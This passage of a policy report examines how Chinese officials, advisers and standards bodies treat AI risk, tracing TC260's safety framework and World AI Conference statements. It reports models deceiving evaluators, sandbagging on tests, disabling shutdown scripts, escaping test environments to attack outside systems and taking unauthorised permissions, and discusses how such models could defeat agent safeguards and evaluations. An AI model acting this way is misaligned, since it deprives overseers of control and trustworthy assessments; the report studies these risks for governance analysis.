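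Gao and the scientists who fear catastrophe therefore agree that the state may stop some kinds of AI, but they disagree about how early it should act. If a Chinese company wanted to let a model redesign its own training, the red line would require human approval before each improvement. Gao's exception could require the same, or it could mean that regulators wait until somebody shows that the model can alter its goals. The reports of his speech mention neither a test for identifying such systems nor who would have to prove what.

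The delay would matter little if a company could reliably tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, but Xue warns that it may not be able to. In that case, Gao could either keep the exception narrow and risk catching dangerous systems too late, or extend it to every model that might be dangerous. The broader exception would cover most frontier models, and restricting all of them would closely resemble the slowdown he rejected.

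Yao and Gao also give the danger very different weight. Taken literally, Yao's sentence implies that people should accept a good deal of lost growth to avoid being eliminated. Gao, with the phrase "one concern or another", treats the dangers of AI as some of the many worries regulators have to balance. Better tests could settle whether companies can spot a dangerous model, but people could still disagree about how much growth is worth giving up for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

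### Reading the warnings as strategy

Gong's remark about vested interests is a polite version of a common suspicion that Western companies warn about AI partly to help themselves. Five Fudan University researchers set out this suspicion at length in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They wrote it in June, after Anthropic warned that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years and called for a way to slow or pause frontier development.

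Their main evidence is the timing. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June, a week after investors had valued it at $965 billion, and published its warning on 4 June. The researchers say that the data in the warning, such as the claim that Anthropic's model wrote more than 80% of the company's new code, also advertised its technical lead to investors. They add that Amodei did not sign the 2023 pause letter, and that Anthropic was helping an American intelligence agency with offensive cyber operations while calling for restraint elsewhere.

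They also think a pause would fail in practice. Companies could train models secretly in private data centres, thousands of small developers would fall outside any agreement, and AI would advance several generations while diplomats negotiated. The largest training runs would be harder to hide.

Part of the Fudan researchers' argument is out of date. They complained that Anthropic had said only vaguely that it was willing to slow down itself. According to Faisal, the company has since delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The delay doesn't prove that its motives are pure, but it goes beyond a statement of willingness. Amodei has also explained why he thought the 2023 pause came too early.

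The Fudan researchers quote several Americans who share this suspicion, including Altman, who called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" before he came to support a slowdown himself. The suspicion does not explain the warnings from Yao and Zeng. Neither is known to own shares in Anthropic, and both were warning about extinction before the company planned its listing.

### How advisers reach the leadership

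Chinese scholars have several ways to reach officials. Xue is a counsellor to the State Council and chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, on which Zeng sits. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms that called for AI to always remain under human control, two years before the subject became common in Chinese diplomacy.

The Politburo's study sessions let a few academics address the top leaders directly. Gao lectured at the first session on AI, in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second, in April 2025. The official account of the April 2025 session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. An invitation shows that the Party respects a scientist, but it is much weaker evidence that the leaders took his advice, because they choose the subject and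 the Party writes the account.

CnAISDA gives some of the most worried experts a shared platform. Singer and colleagues trace its history to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. Chinese experts with good foreign contacts wanted a counterpart, and several said so at a BAAI conference in June 2024. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, presented CnAISDA in Paris in February 2025, during an international AI summit. Yao, Xue and Zeng were the other leading figures behind it.

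The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Tsinghua is the central member, and the association's listed address and telephone number are there. Forming a network meant the government did not have to choose between the rival groups. It may also have brought in a representative of industry, since the China Center for Information Industry Development had done little work on AI safety.

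In June 2025 CnAISDA had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association itself mainly represented China abroad, and its website was only in English.

Its official standing is just as unclear. Fu wrote that it had "government support" but did not say from which department. If it answers to the NDRC, as Sheehan heard, it can reach powerful officials, but its supervisor's main job is economic growth.

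CnAISDA also presents itself a little differently in each language. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name, and the order is reversed in Chinese. The English title of the Paris event referred to cooperation on AI safety and inclusive development, while Guangming Online, a state news site, gave the theme as AI technology and progress in its applications. In the English text handed out there, the association called on governments and scientists to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could threaten human survival. In the Chinese text, it asked only for early warning. The difference matters because a threshold gives a way to show that a company has gone too far, though it may only be the result of loose translation.

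### How far they speak for the government

Chinese experts rarely contradict the Party in public, and some repeat messages that officials have given them. Logogram argues that they still have a good deal of freedom on subjects the leadership has not settled. It also doubts that their warnings are staged for foreigners, because many come from Chinese-language speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted those speeches abroad. That seems right, although a scientist may also talk about extinction to look far-sighted or attract research money.

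Gong's views as an adviser are hard to tell apart from the official line. In a July 2026 interview with Lin and Chen of the *Global Times*, he went through the main points of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference and praised China's diplomacy. But he also said that AI in robots and other machines carries "far graver risks" than a chatbot's false answers, and he called responsible human oversight the biggest challenge. His demand in December for mandatory incident reporting was more specific and is better evidence of his own views.

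The government's public position on risk is closest to Xue's. Premier Li Qiang said in Dalian in June 2026 that the risks of losing control of technology were "increasingly prominent" and that there could be "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. He wanted governance to catch up with the technology but did not call for slower development. Gao's "development is paramount" is blunter than the official wording on growth, but it fairly describes how officials have treated AI since 2023. No Chinese leader has said anything as stark as Yao's sentence about elimination.

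Gao's exception goes slightly further than the ministries have. The foreign ministry has called only for general safeguards, and the AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, whereas Gao named a kind of system that the state might restrict. In December 2026 this was still one adviser's opinion, but his speech will look like an early sign of policy if the drafters of the AI law adopt that category.

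## How loss of control entered Chinese official documents

Chinese technical committees were writing about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, years before Xi spoke of it. In a 2019 white paper, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, worried that autonomous algorithms might begin to improve themselves. An early draft of its standard for testing generative AI mentioned long-term risks such as AI deceiving people. From July 2024, the Party's instructions also mentioned loss of control, and TC260 described it in much more detail.

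### The Party's instructions

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on reform that included a clause telling officials to establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The clause is in a passage on public safety that also covers workplace accidents, food and medicines, and biological hazards. The decision deals with generative AI separately, in a passage about managing the internet, so the drafters apparently saw AI as a possible cause of accidents as well as a source of unwelcome content. But the clause doesn't mention loss of control or specify what the system should prevent.

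Xi went further at the Politburo's study session in April 2025, when he asked for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. He also wanted China to "firmly retain the initiative in the development and governance" of AI (English version from Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). This is a different kind of control, because China could lose the initiative to a foreign rival even if every AI system stayed under human control.

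His January 2026 remark that AI must not "spiral out of control" is closer to the scientists' worry, but it is still ambiguous because the phrase could also describe an industry or a price war. He was clearer in July 2026, when he called for AI to stay under human control. He did not explain how that control might be lost, but TC260 has.

### Three versions of the Framework

TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has replaced it with a new version every September since. Its original purpose was to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The CAC supervised the drafting of version 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and the drafters included two of the CAC's research and technical centres.

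| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of loss of control | A future ethical risk, in which AI competes with people for control | The same risk, plus a general principle of preventing it | Also a present flaw in models and a danger from agents |
| Causes named | Self-awareness, self-copying and power-seeking | The same, after a possible sudden leap in intelligence | Weak safety training, forbidden shortcuts to a goal, self-improvement |
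| Main safeguards | Emergency controls in key sectors and a fallback to people or older systems | Final human decisions at critical stages | Limited permissions for agents, human approval of risky actions, repeated testing |
| Who should act | Mainly developers, service providers and users | The same, with more cooperation across borders and industries | Companies first, under government rules and monitoring |

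In version 1.0, TC260 put loss of control last among the ethical risks. It said it could not rule out that AI would one day gather resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control (与人类争夺控制权). Including self-awareness made the risk sound remote, but a program that copied itself to other servers to finish a job would be hard to stop even if it weren't self-aware.

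The safeguards in 1.0 did not fit this risk very well. TC260 recommended emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and health, and advised users in key sectors to be ready to switch back to human staff or older systems. These measures would help a hospital whose diagnostic software failed, but would do little about a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. TC260 also proposed registering AI systems above a threshold of computing power or reasoning ability, but gave no figure. Registration would have tied oversight to what a model can do, which China's binding rules seldom do.

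Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. TC260 kept most of its description of the risk and added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The larger change was a new principle on preventing loss of control, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also highlights. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 asked that people keep ultimate control.

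*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a roadmap for future standards and as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Leading companies helped write version 2.0, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). Their involvement probably made the advice more practical, but it also gave them a say in what regulators might later ask of them.

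### Misbehaving models in version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds "behaviour departing from expectations" (行为偏离预期) to its list of "inherent" risks, which are flaws in the technology itself. Under the new entry, a model pursuing a goal may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around its safeguards. The entry doesn't mention self-awareness. The framework still lists AI escaping human control as a "derivative" risk, one of AI's wider effects on society. Listing part of the problem as a flaw in the technology makes it something developers should fix now, while a derivative risk is easier to leave to society and the future.

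The document covers four kinds of behaviour that safety researchers have worried about for years:

- **Recursive self-improvement.** In the preface TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend of "recursive self-improvement" (自我递归提升), in the English wording that MIRI quotes. Whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control "demands attention and vigilance".
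- **Deception.** Models may actively deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions (主动欺骗评测人员、隐藏真实能力、拒绝用户指令).
- **Shutdown resistance.** Some models, when told to stop, reportedly carried on with their task by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
- **Underperformance on tests.** Some models that noticed they were being tested reportedly did worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, to get a better assessment. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

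TC260 also describes models that escaped a test environment and broke into real outside systems to raise their scores. This closely matches the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In a later passage on cyberattacks, TC260 warns that an agent given a legitimate task may independently form an intention to attack and, in severe cases, cause a large incident without warning.

TC260 attributes the shutdown and test cases to industry reports. It doesn't name the models or report Chinese tests of its own in that passage, so the document is better evidence that Chinese officials follow this research than that they have found the same behaviour in Chinese models. They were following it before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September. The TC260 document came out two days after the essay and, at about 130 bilingual pages, is too long to have been written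 in reply. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, also warned on 1 September about frontier models escaping test environments and attacking real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

TC260 writes that the self-improvement trend has already appeared, which counts somewhat against Kyle Chan's view that Chinese policymakers think a take-off is still far away. Other Chinese institutions have been less worried. Around the end of 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. That ranking came before the accidents of summer 2026, and the think tank may have changed its view since.

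Despite its alarm, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) in the opening principles of 3.0 and does not argue for slowing down. The same paragraph supports research on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, and a separate principle repeats Xi's request for monitoring, warning and emergency response. An official could cite the document to support either faster development or stronger safeguards, much as they could with the formula of "development and security".

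### Safeguards, and the models they have to restrain

The most detailed safeguards in 3.0 concern agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean account of the document, compares them to how an organisation manages staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person approves its riskier actions, and when the operator retires an agent, they withdraw its credentials and stop any processes still running. TC260 also added five risk grades and a scheme for regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies can escape some liability for mistakes.

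These are good rules for an agent that is careless or has been hacked. If a booking agent needs approval to spend more than 500 yuan, a mistake costs little. The rules are less reliable against the models TC260 itself describes, which take permissions nobody gave them. Limits on those models would have to be enforced from outside the model, by servers and software it cannot alter.

Testing has a similar weakness, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. TC260 concedes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. Li Yangchun, of one of the research bodies behind 3.0, says its approach combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and inspections by regulators, with tests that change as the technology does. The changing tests should help, since a model may not recognise an unfamiliar one, but a model that does recognise them can still pass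 all three kinds of check.

Some of the testing hardly exists yet. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), which reports his remarks, also says that government departments should write rules and standards and monitor the results, while companies should carry the main responsibility from design to retirement. Industry bodies should share information about incidents and help to write standards.

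No outsider is permanently based inside the company under this arrangement. Outlook India notes that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed embedding independent monitors in AI companies. Third-party checks and inspections could provide some of the same oversight, but a visiting inspector is less likely than an embedded monitor to notice a problem that developed during months of internal research.

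### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day before TC260 released version 3.0, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China used AI products, which processed over 140 trillion tokens a day.

He listed six risks, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives in his Chinese wording:

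1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
2. AI makes it cheaper and easier to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect data, and careless Chinese users give secrets away to foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use national security as a reason to withhold technology, and monopolise standards.
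5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility strain social governance, and the law falls behind.
6. AI changes warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

The first risk concerns the Party's rule. Chen said hostile use of AI threatened China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security", as translated in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Under the second, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The fourth is the familiar complaint about American export controls.

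None of the six risks is an AI system acting against the wishes of the people who run it. The fifth comes closest, because it includes automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible, but Chen treats them as a problem of law and public trust. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) reports that he wants to address the six risks with Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety, regular guidance on risks, and more research on chips and other core technology. More Chinese chips would make China less dependent on American suppliers, but they would not by themselves help keep a model under control, and they could help companies build more powerful ones.

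World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the United States, contrasts the essay with American warnings about AI escaping control. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks Beijing used the essay to tell companies and foreign rivals before the September summit that it would not compromise data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

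Gao is probably right about political security, which the Party seldom bargains over. But his conclusion that Beijing sees AI safety as a contest rather than a shared task is harder to reconcile with the two governments' agreement, less than two weeks later, to set up a channel for AI incidents. An intelligence minister's essay can also be expected to focus on hostile foreigners.

Chen's ministry has also discussed AI that acts by itself. On 17 September, China News Service's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛”* (2026) relayed details from the ministry about AI that, according to the headline, "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum".

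### Telling the two dangers apart

Chen's essay and Framework 3.0 both came out under the CAC's supervision and share much of their vocabulary, including *anquan*, "risk warning" and "monitoring". A reader could therefore easily mistake Chen's essay for another official warning about runaway AI, or dismiss 3.0 as another attempt to control speech.

In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" (可控) has often described equipment that China can rely on because no foreign supplier can cut it off or tamper with it. A domestic model could be controllable in this sense even if its operators could not shut it down. So Xi's earlier phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" does not by itself show that he was thinking about AI escaping its operators' control.

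The two dangers differ in whether a perfectly obedient AI would solve the problem. Obedience would stop an agent from disabling its own shutdown script, but it would only help someone who uses a chatbot to write ten thousand political rumours. By this test, Chen's first, third, fourth and sixth risks are about people and governments. The second is too, as he describes it, although TC260 shows how the same hacking skill becomes dangerous when an agent starts an attack nobody ordered.

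The Framework also mixes technical safety with geopolitics. In the chapter that covers shutdown resistance, TC260 lists foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI because they can interrupt the supply of chips and software. OhmyNews reports that the appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A foreign government could agree with everything TC260 writes about deceptive models and still be unable to sign a document that includes these parts.

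Some measures would serve both AI safety and censorship. A monitoring centre that tracks how people use AI could detect an AI agent attacking a power company or a citizen writing about a banned subject. Whether it improved safety would depend on what its staff were ordered to look for.

### How much of this is binding

Most of these texts impose no duties on companies. The Framework is only guidance, even though AGORA lists version 1.0 as "enacted". Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television that version 3.0 was not mandatory law but that regulators could use it as a yardstick when supervising companies. His interview appears in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A company that depends on the CAC's approval would be unwise to ignore it. But the Framework has no published penalties, so outsiders can't tell whether regulators are using it.

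In early 2025, high-level government plans for public safety and emergencies also referred to AI safety, and national plans for technical standards explicitly mentioned frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #19*. A standards body later issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. *AI Safety in China #23* found that these created useful procedures but referred to frontier risks only briefly. The guidelines therefore give local officials much less help with a system that resists being switched off than with whom to call after an AI accident.

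The finished standards lag further behind. China's first national standards on AI security, released in final form in 2025, concentrated on current harms and left out emerging frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*. In 2026 China also issued a standards document on agent identities, with the code GB/Z, which marks it as technical guidance. Version 3.0 builds on that document.

The AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 created no new legal requirements, as *AI Safety in China #23* noted when the legislature passed it. The joint opinions on agents that ministries issued in May 2026 are more specific. In them, the ministries named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and asked developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and to leave the final decision to the user. Companies will take these opinions seriously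 because they come from powerful ministries, but such opinions normally carry no penalties of their own.

The most likely route to a binding rule is a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which China has begun to draft. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final version requires companies to prove that an agent stops when told to, shutdown resistance, previously just listed as a risk, will become grounds for keeping a product off the Chinese market.

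## World AI Conference statements from 2018 to 2026 compared

While technical committees were writing about AI that resists shutdown, China's leaders were describing their AI policy in broader terms at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Their statements there are useful for tracking changes in stance because the occasion stays much the same from year to year, but uneven records limit the comparison. Xi's 2018 text was a short letter, and the main records of Premier Li Qiang's 2024 and 2025 speeches are official news reports. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter whose staff heard the 2025 speech, notes that the government did not publish Li's full remarks. The government published Xi's 2026 speech in full.

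### From a letter to a proposal

Li Qiang, then Party secretary of Shanghai, read out Xi's letter at the first conference in September 2018, according to Dahe.cn (2018). USITO's *China’s top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* records that Vice-Premier Liu He gave a keynote. Xi wrote that AI was giving the economy new impetus. He said that countries needed to cooperate to seize the opportunity and handle "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, in the wording of SHINE's *Xi urges joint efforts on digital economy*. These are policy areas rather than dangers, and none is specific to AI.

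For some years afterwards, the conference was better known for its guests. Thome (2026) reports in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* that Elon Musk and Alibaba founder Jack Ma debated the future of AI there in 2019.

Li returned to the conference as premier in July 2024, and Concordia AI says that nobody of his rank had attended before. He spoke of challenges in law, security, employment and ethics. Xi had listed the same challenges in 2018, along with governance. Xinhua's *Chinese premier urges consensus-building among countries on AI development* (2024) lists Li's three suggestions, the first on innovation and the last on governance. Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024) adds that he asked for free trade in equipment and a non-discriminatory environment for AI. These requests were a polite objection to the American chip controls.

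The declaration from the same conference, published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office as the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), was much more specific about risk. Its first chapter is on development and its second is on safety. The participants promised to protect personal data, prevent hacking, fight disinformation and stop terrorists and criminal gangs from using AI. Nearly all these dangers come from people who misuse AI or handle data badly. The declaration says very little about AI going wrong by itself, beyond asking for human supervision and for technology that people can review, monitor and trace.

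Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that Li said in July 2025 that AI must remain a tool that people control. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that he named as risks hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI. He was blunter about foreign curbs than the year before. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* quotes his warning that "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" would leave AI to a few countries and companies. He also called the shortage of chips a bottleneck. His main announcement was a proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation, the future WAICO.

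The conference also issued the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Its tenth point, on safety, calls for risk testing, emergency response, shared information about threats, and more work on interpretability, or finding out why a model behaves as it does. These measures would all help against loss of control, but the plan does not mention that risk by name. Concordia AI was unsure what the plan would achieve, because it was issued in the conference's name rather than the central government's and did not say who would carry it out.

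Some speakers went further than the official texts. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured to the Politburo that April, told the conference that an AI that controlled its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The conference also held its first plenary session on safety. The number of smaller forums on AI safety and governance rose only from 15 to 16.

### Seven texts side by side

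The table gives the answers to the same questions for each text.

| Text and speaker | What comes first | Risks named | Loss of control named? | Foreign curbs criticised? | Institution or action promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, 2018 (Xi) | Economic opportunity | "New issues" in five policy areas | No | No | Willingness to share opportunities |
| Speech, 2024 (Li) | Innovation | Challenges in four policy areas | No | Indirectly | Cooperation in general |
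| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 (participants) | Development | Data leaks, hacking, disinformation, terrorism and crime, job losses | No | Indirectly ("avoid technical barriers") | Support for a global mechanism, with the UN as main channel |
| Speech, 2025 (Li) | Technical progress and growth | Hallucinations, deepfakes, proliferation | No, but people must control AI | Yes | A world AI cooperation organisation |
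| Action Plan, 2025 (conference) | AI's opportunities | Data security, bias, misuse, energy use | No | Indirectly ("remove technology barriers") | 13 proposals, no body to carry them out |
| Speech, 2026 (Xi) | Openness and innovation | "Inherent and secondary" risks, misuse, loss of control | Yes, once | Yes | WAICO, training places, regional centres |
| Chair's Statement, 2026 (conference chair) | Innovation | Threats to infrastructure, risks from agents, terrorism and crime, effects on jobs | No, but AI must stay under human control | Indirectly (stable supply chains, fair competition) | WAICO, a call for global crisis mechanisms |

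The term "loss of control" was new at the conference in 2026, and only one of the seven texts uses it. Xi had already called for AI to stay under human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

### Xi's speech of July 2026, point by point

Xi began with a 1956 American workshop where young researchers proposed the idea of artificial intelligence. Kaiser Kuo, the host of Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), thought it remarkable that Xi credited the United States when relations were so poor. Xi then asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to keep decisions secure when algorithms help make them.

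Xi's first main point in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) was about growth. He called AI a "new engine of world economic growth", in the official English text, and asked countries to encourage open source and spread AI through old and new industries. Foreign specialists had been listening for a retreat on open source, because some people expected safety worries to stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan found only a restatement of existing policy.

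Safety came second. Xi asked for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning, and emergency response. Laws could restrict what companies build, but Xi did not ask for that. The other three measures would help officials detect and respond to problems in systems that already exist or nearly do. The list resembles the one from the Politburo's study session in April 2025, which outsiders knew only from a summary.

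He also asked the audience to take AI's "inherent and secondary" risks seriously. The Chinese text uses *neisheng* and *yansheng*, the same words TC260 uses in its Framework for "inherent" and "derivative" risks. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, thinks the prominence of this phrase matters. She says Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end or mention it briefly in a list of other topics.

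In his next sentence, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, treated the speech as a rebuke to Washington. Like TC260's Framework, the speech combines the safety point with the complaint about export controls.

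Xi's third and fourth points were about cultural diversity and global governance. He wanted countries to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and warned of a "new historical injustice" if poorer countries fell behind.

The official English translation of his remarks on China's own record made him sound slightly keener on safety than he was. It reads that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", whereas in Chinese he used the familiar formula that China has always given equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重).

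Xi promised an AI weather-warning system to 30 developing countries, but some of them may already have it. A day earlier, Xinhua's *Jointly advancing sound, safe, orderly AI development for human well-being* (2026) had reported that more than 40 countries were using the system. Xi may have meant a fuller installation or 30 additional countries, but it is unclear from the published figures how much the pledge adds.

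Near the end, Xi said AI was advancing at "a staggering speed", so people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the original Chinese, he tied these measures more closely to speed. The faster AI develops, he said, the more precisely regulators must judge how far to go and the more promptly they must improve measures against *shikong* (失控), or loss of control. Xi wanted safeguards to keep up with AI, and his words about judging how far to go can be read as a warning against too much regulation as well as too little.

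### How much of the speech is about risk

The English text has about 1,370 words. A count by subject gives these rounded figures:

| Subject | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and safety | 160 | 12% |
| Objection to overstretched security | 26 | 2% |
| Growth and innovation | 270 | 20% |
| Aid to other countries and WAICO | 275 | 20% |
| Greetings, culture, global governance and the rest | 640 | 47% |

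The risk figure consists of 75 words in the second point, 65 words on safety in China and a 19-word sentence on loss of control. Adding Xi's opening questions about thinking machines, algorithms and ethics would raise the risk share to about 14%. If aid counts as development, development gets more than three times as many words as risk.

Measured by share of text, the conference's attention to risk has not grown steadily. The safety chapter takes up about a quarter of the 2024 declaration, the safety point about 11% of the 2025 Action Plan, and the four security points about 16% of the 2026 Chair's Statement. These are different kinds of document, and the 2024 chapter is long partly because it covers privacy. Even so, the shares do not show that Beijing has become more worried, and a case for that would have to rest on what the texts say about risk.

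### The Chair's Statement

The Chair's Statement is more specific about frontier AI than Xi was. In the version given by Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the first of its 15 points is about innovation, and the seventh to the tenth are about security. In the eighth point, the statement warns of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asks the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence", build guardrails into their models and deploy frontier models safely. In the ninth, it calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and for their actions to be traceable.

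The request for prudence is the closest any of the seven texts comes to limiting the pace of AI development. But a company could be prudent by slowing down or by testing more without slowing down, and the drafters did not say which they meant. The request also applied mostly to American companies, because they had the most capable models at the time.

Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) describes the four-day conference in the past tense but is dated the first day, so the delegates could hardly have worked it out during the meetings. It is better evidence of what the Chinese hosts wanted to say than of what more than a hundred delegations believed.

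Yao Xu of Fudan University explained the statement to Chinese readers in a Xinhua article, *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement* (Yao, 2026). He warns against seeing only risk and stifling innovation with restrictions, and also against pursuing speed and leaving governance until problems appear. He thinks the statement's points on large models, agents and infrastructure show governance moving from principles to specific problems. That is fair, although the statement assigns no duties and sets no deadlines.

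At the conference, the NDRC and other departments issued a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The industry ministry helped guide a separate plan on AI ethics, also released there, which Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes as a call for countries to act in light of their national conditions.

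### What changed between 2018 and 2026

The most visible change was in the seniority of the speakers. A vice-premier gave the keynote in 2018, the premier spoke in 2024 and 2025, and the president spoke in 2026. The 2018 letter also carried Xi's authority, so the change mainly shows how much public attention he was willing to give the subject, since a keynote in Shanghai takes much more of a leader's time than a letter.

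The statements also became more specific about risk, though not steadily. They listed policy areas in 2018 and particular kinds of misuse in the 2024 declaration. Li's short list in 2025 covered the faults of ordinary chatbots. The 2026 texts covered flaws in the technology, threats to infrastructure, the behaviour of agents and loss of control.

Finally, China had an institution to show for its diplomacy, once WAICO had gone from a proposal to a signed agreement in a year.

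Development came before safety in all seven texts, and none proposed a ceiling on capability. From 2024 onwards the speakers objected to foreign curbs, first indirectly and then openly. The 2018 letter raised no such objection, since it came four years before the broad American controls on AI chips.

### How specialists read the 2026 conference

Specialists who went to Shanghai came back with quite different impressions of the safety language, and Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) disagree among themselves in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, calls Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking". A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". Triolo also points to a growing network of institutions that test advanced models, especially the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But he found little public evidence that the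 laboratory can demand to see a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one.

Alvin Graylin, who studies technology at the New York-based Asia Society, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He writes that Chinese AI companies mostly treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules and give little priority to the risk of losing control of AI. He concluded that proposals to address that risk were unlikely to gain much support in Beijing, but that joint work against people who misuse AI for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons had better prospects.

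Triolo's evidence comes mostly from researchers and Graylin's from regulators and companies, so the two men were partly describing different groups. Graylin's account of the regulators soon looked too narrow. Within two months TC260, which answers to the CAC, had described deceptive models and resistance to shutdown in detail, and Beijing had agreed to a channel for AI incidents. His account of the companies' priorities is harder to dismiss, because few binding rules required companies to think about loss of control.

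Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, says in the DigiChina collection that July was the first known time Xi spoke of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. She says his similar remark in January was about future technologies in general. She doubts that he meant exactly what Western safety researchers mean. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power. In that sense, a hospital could lose control of its AI if its doctors stopped questioning the diagnoses, even if the system worked as instructed.

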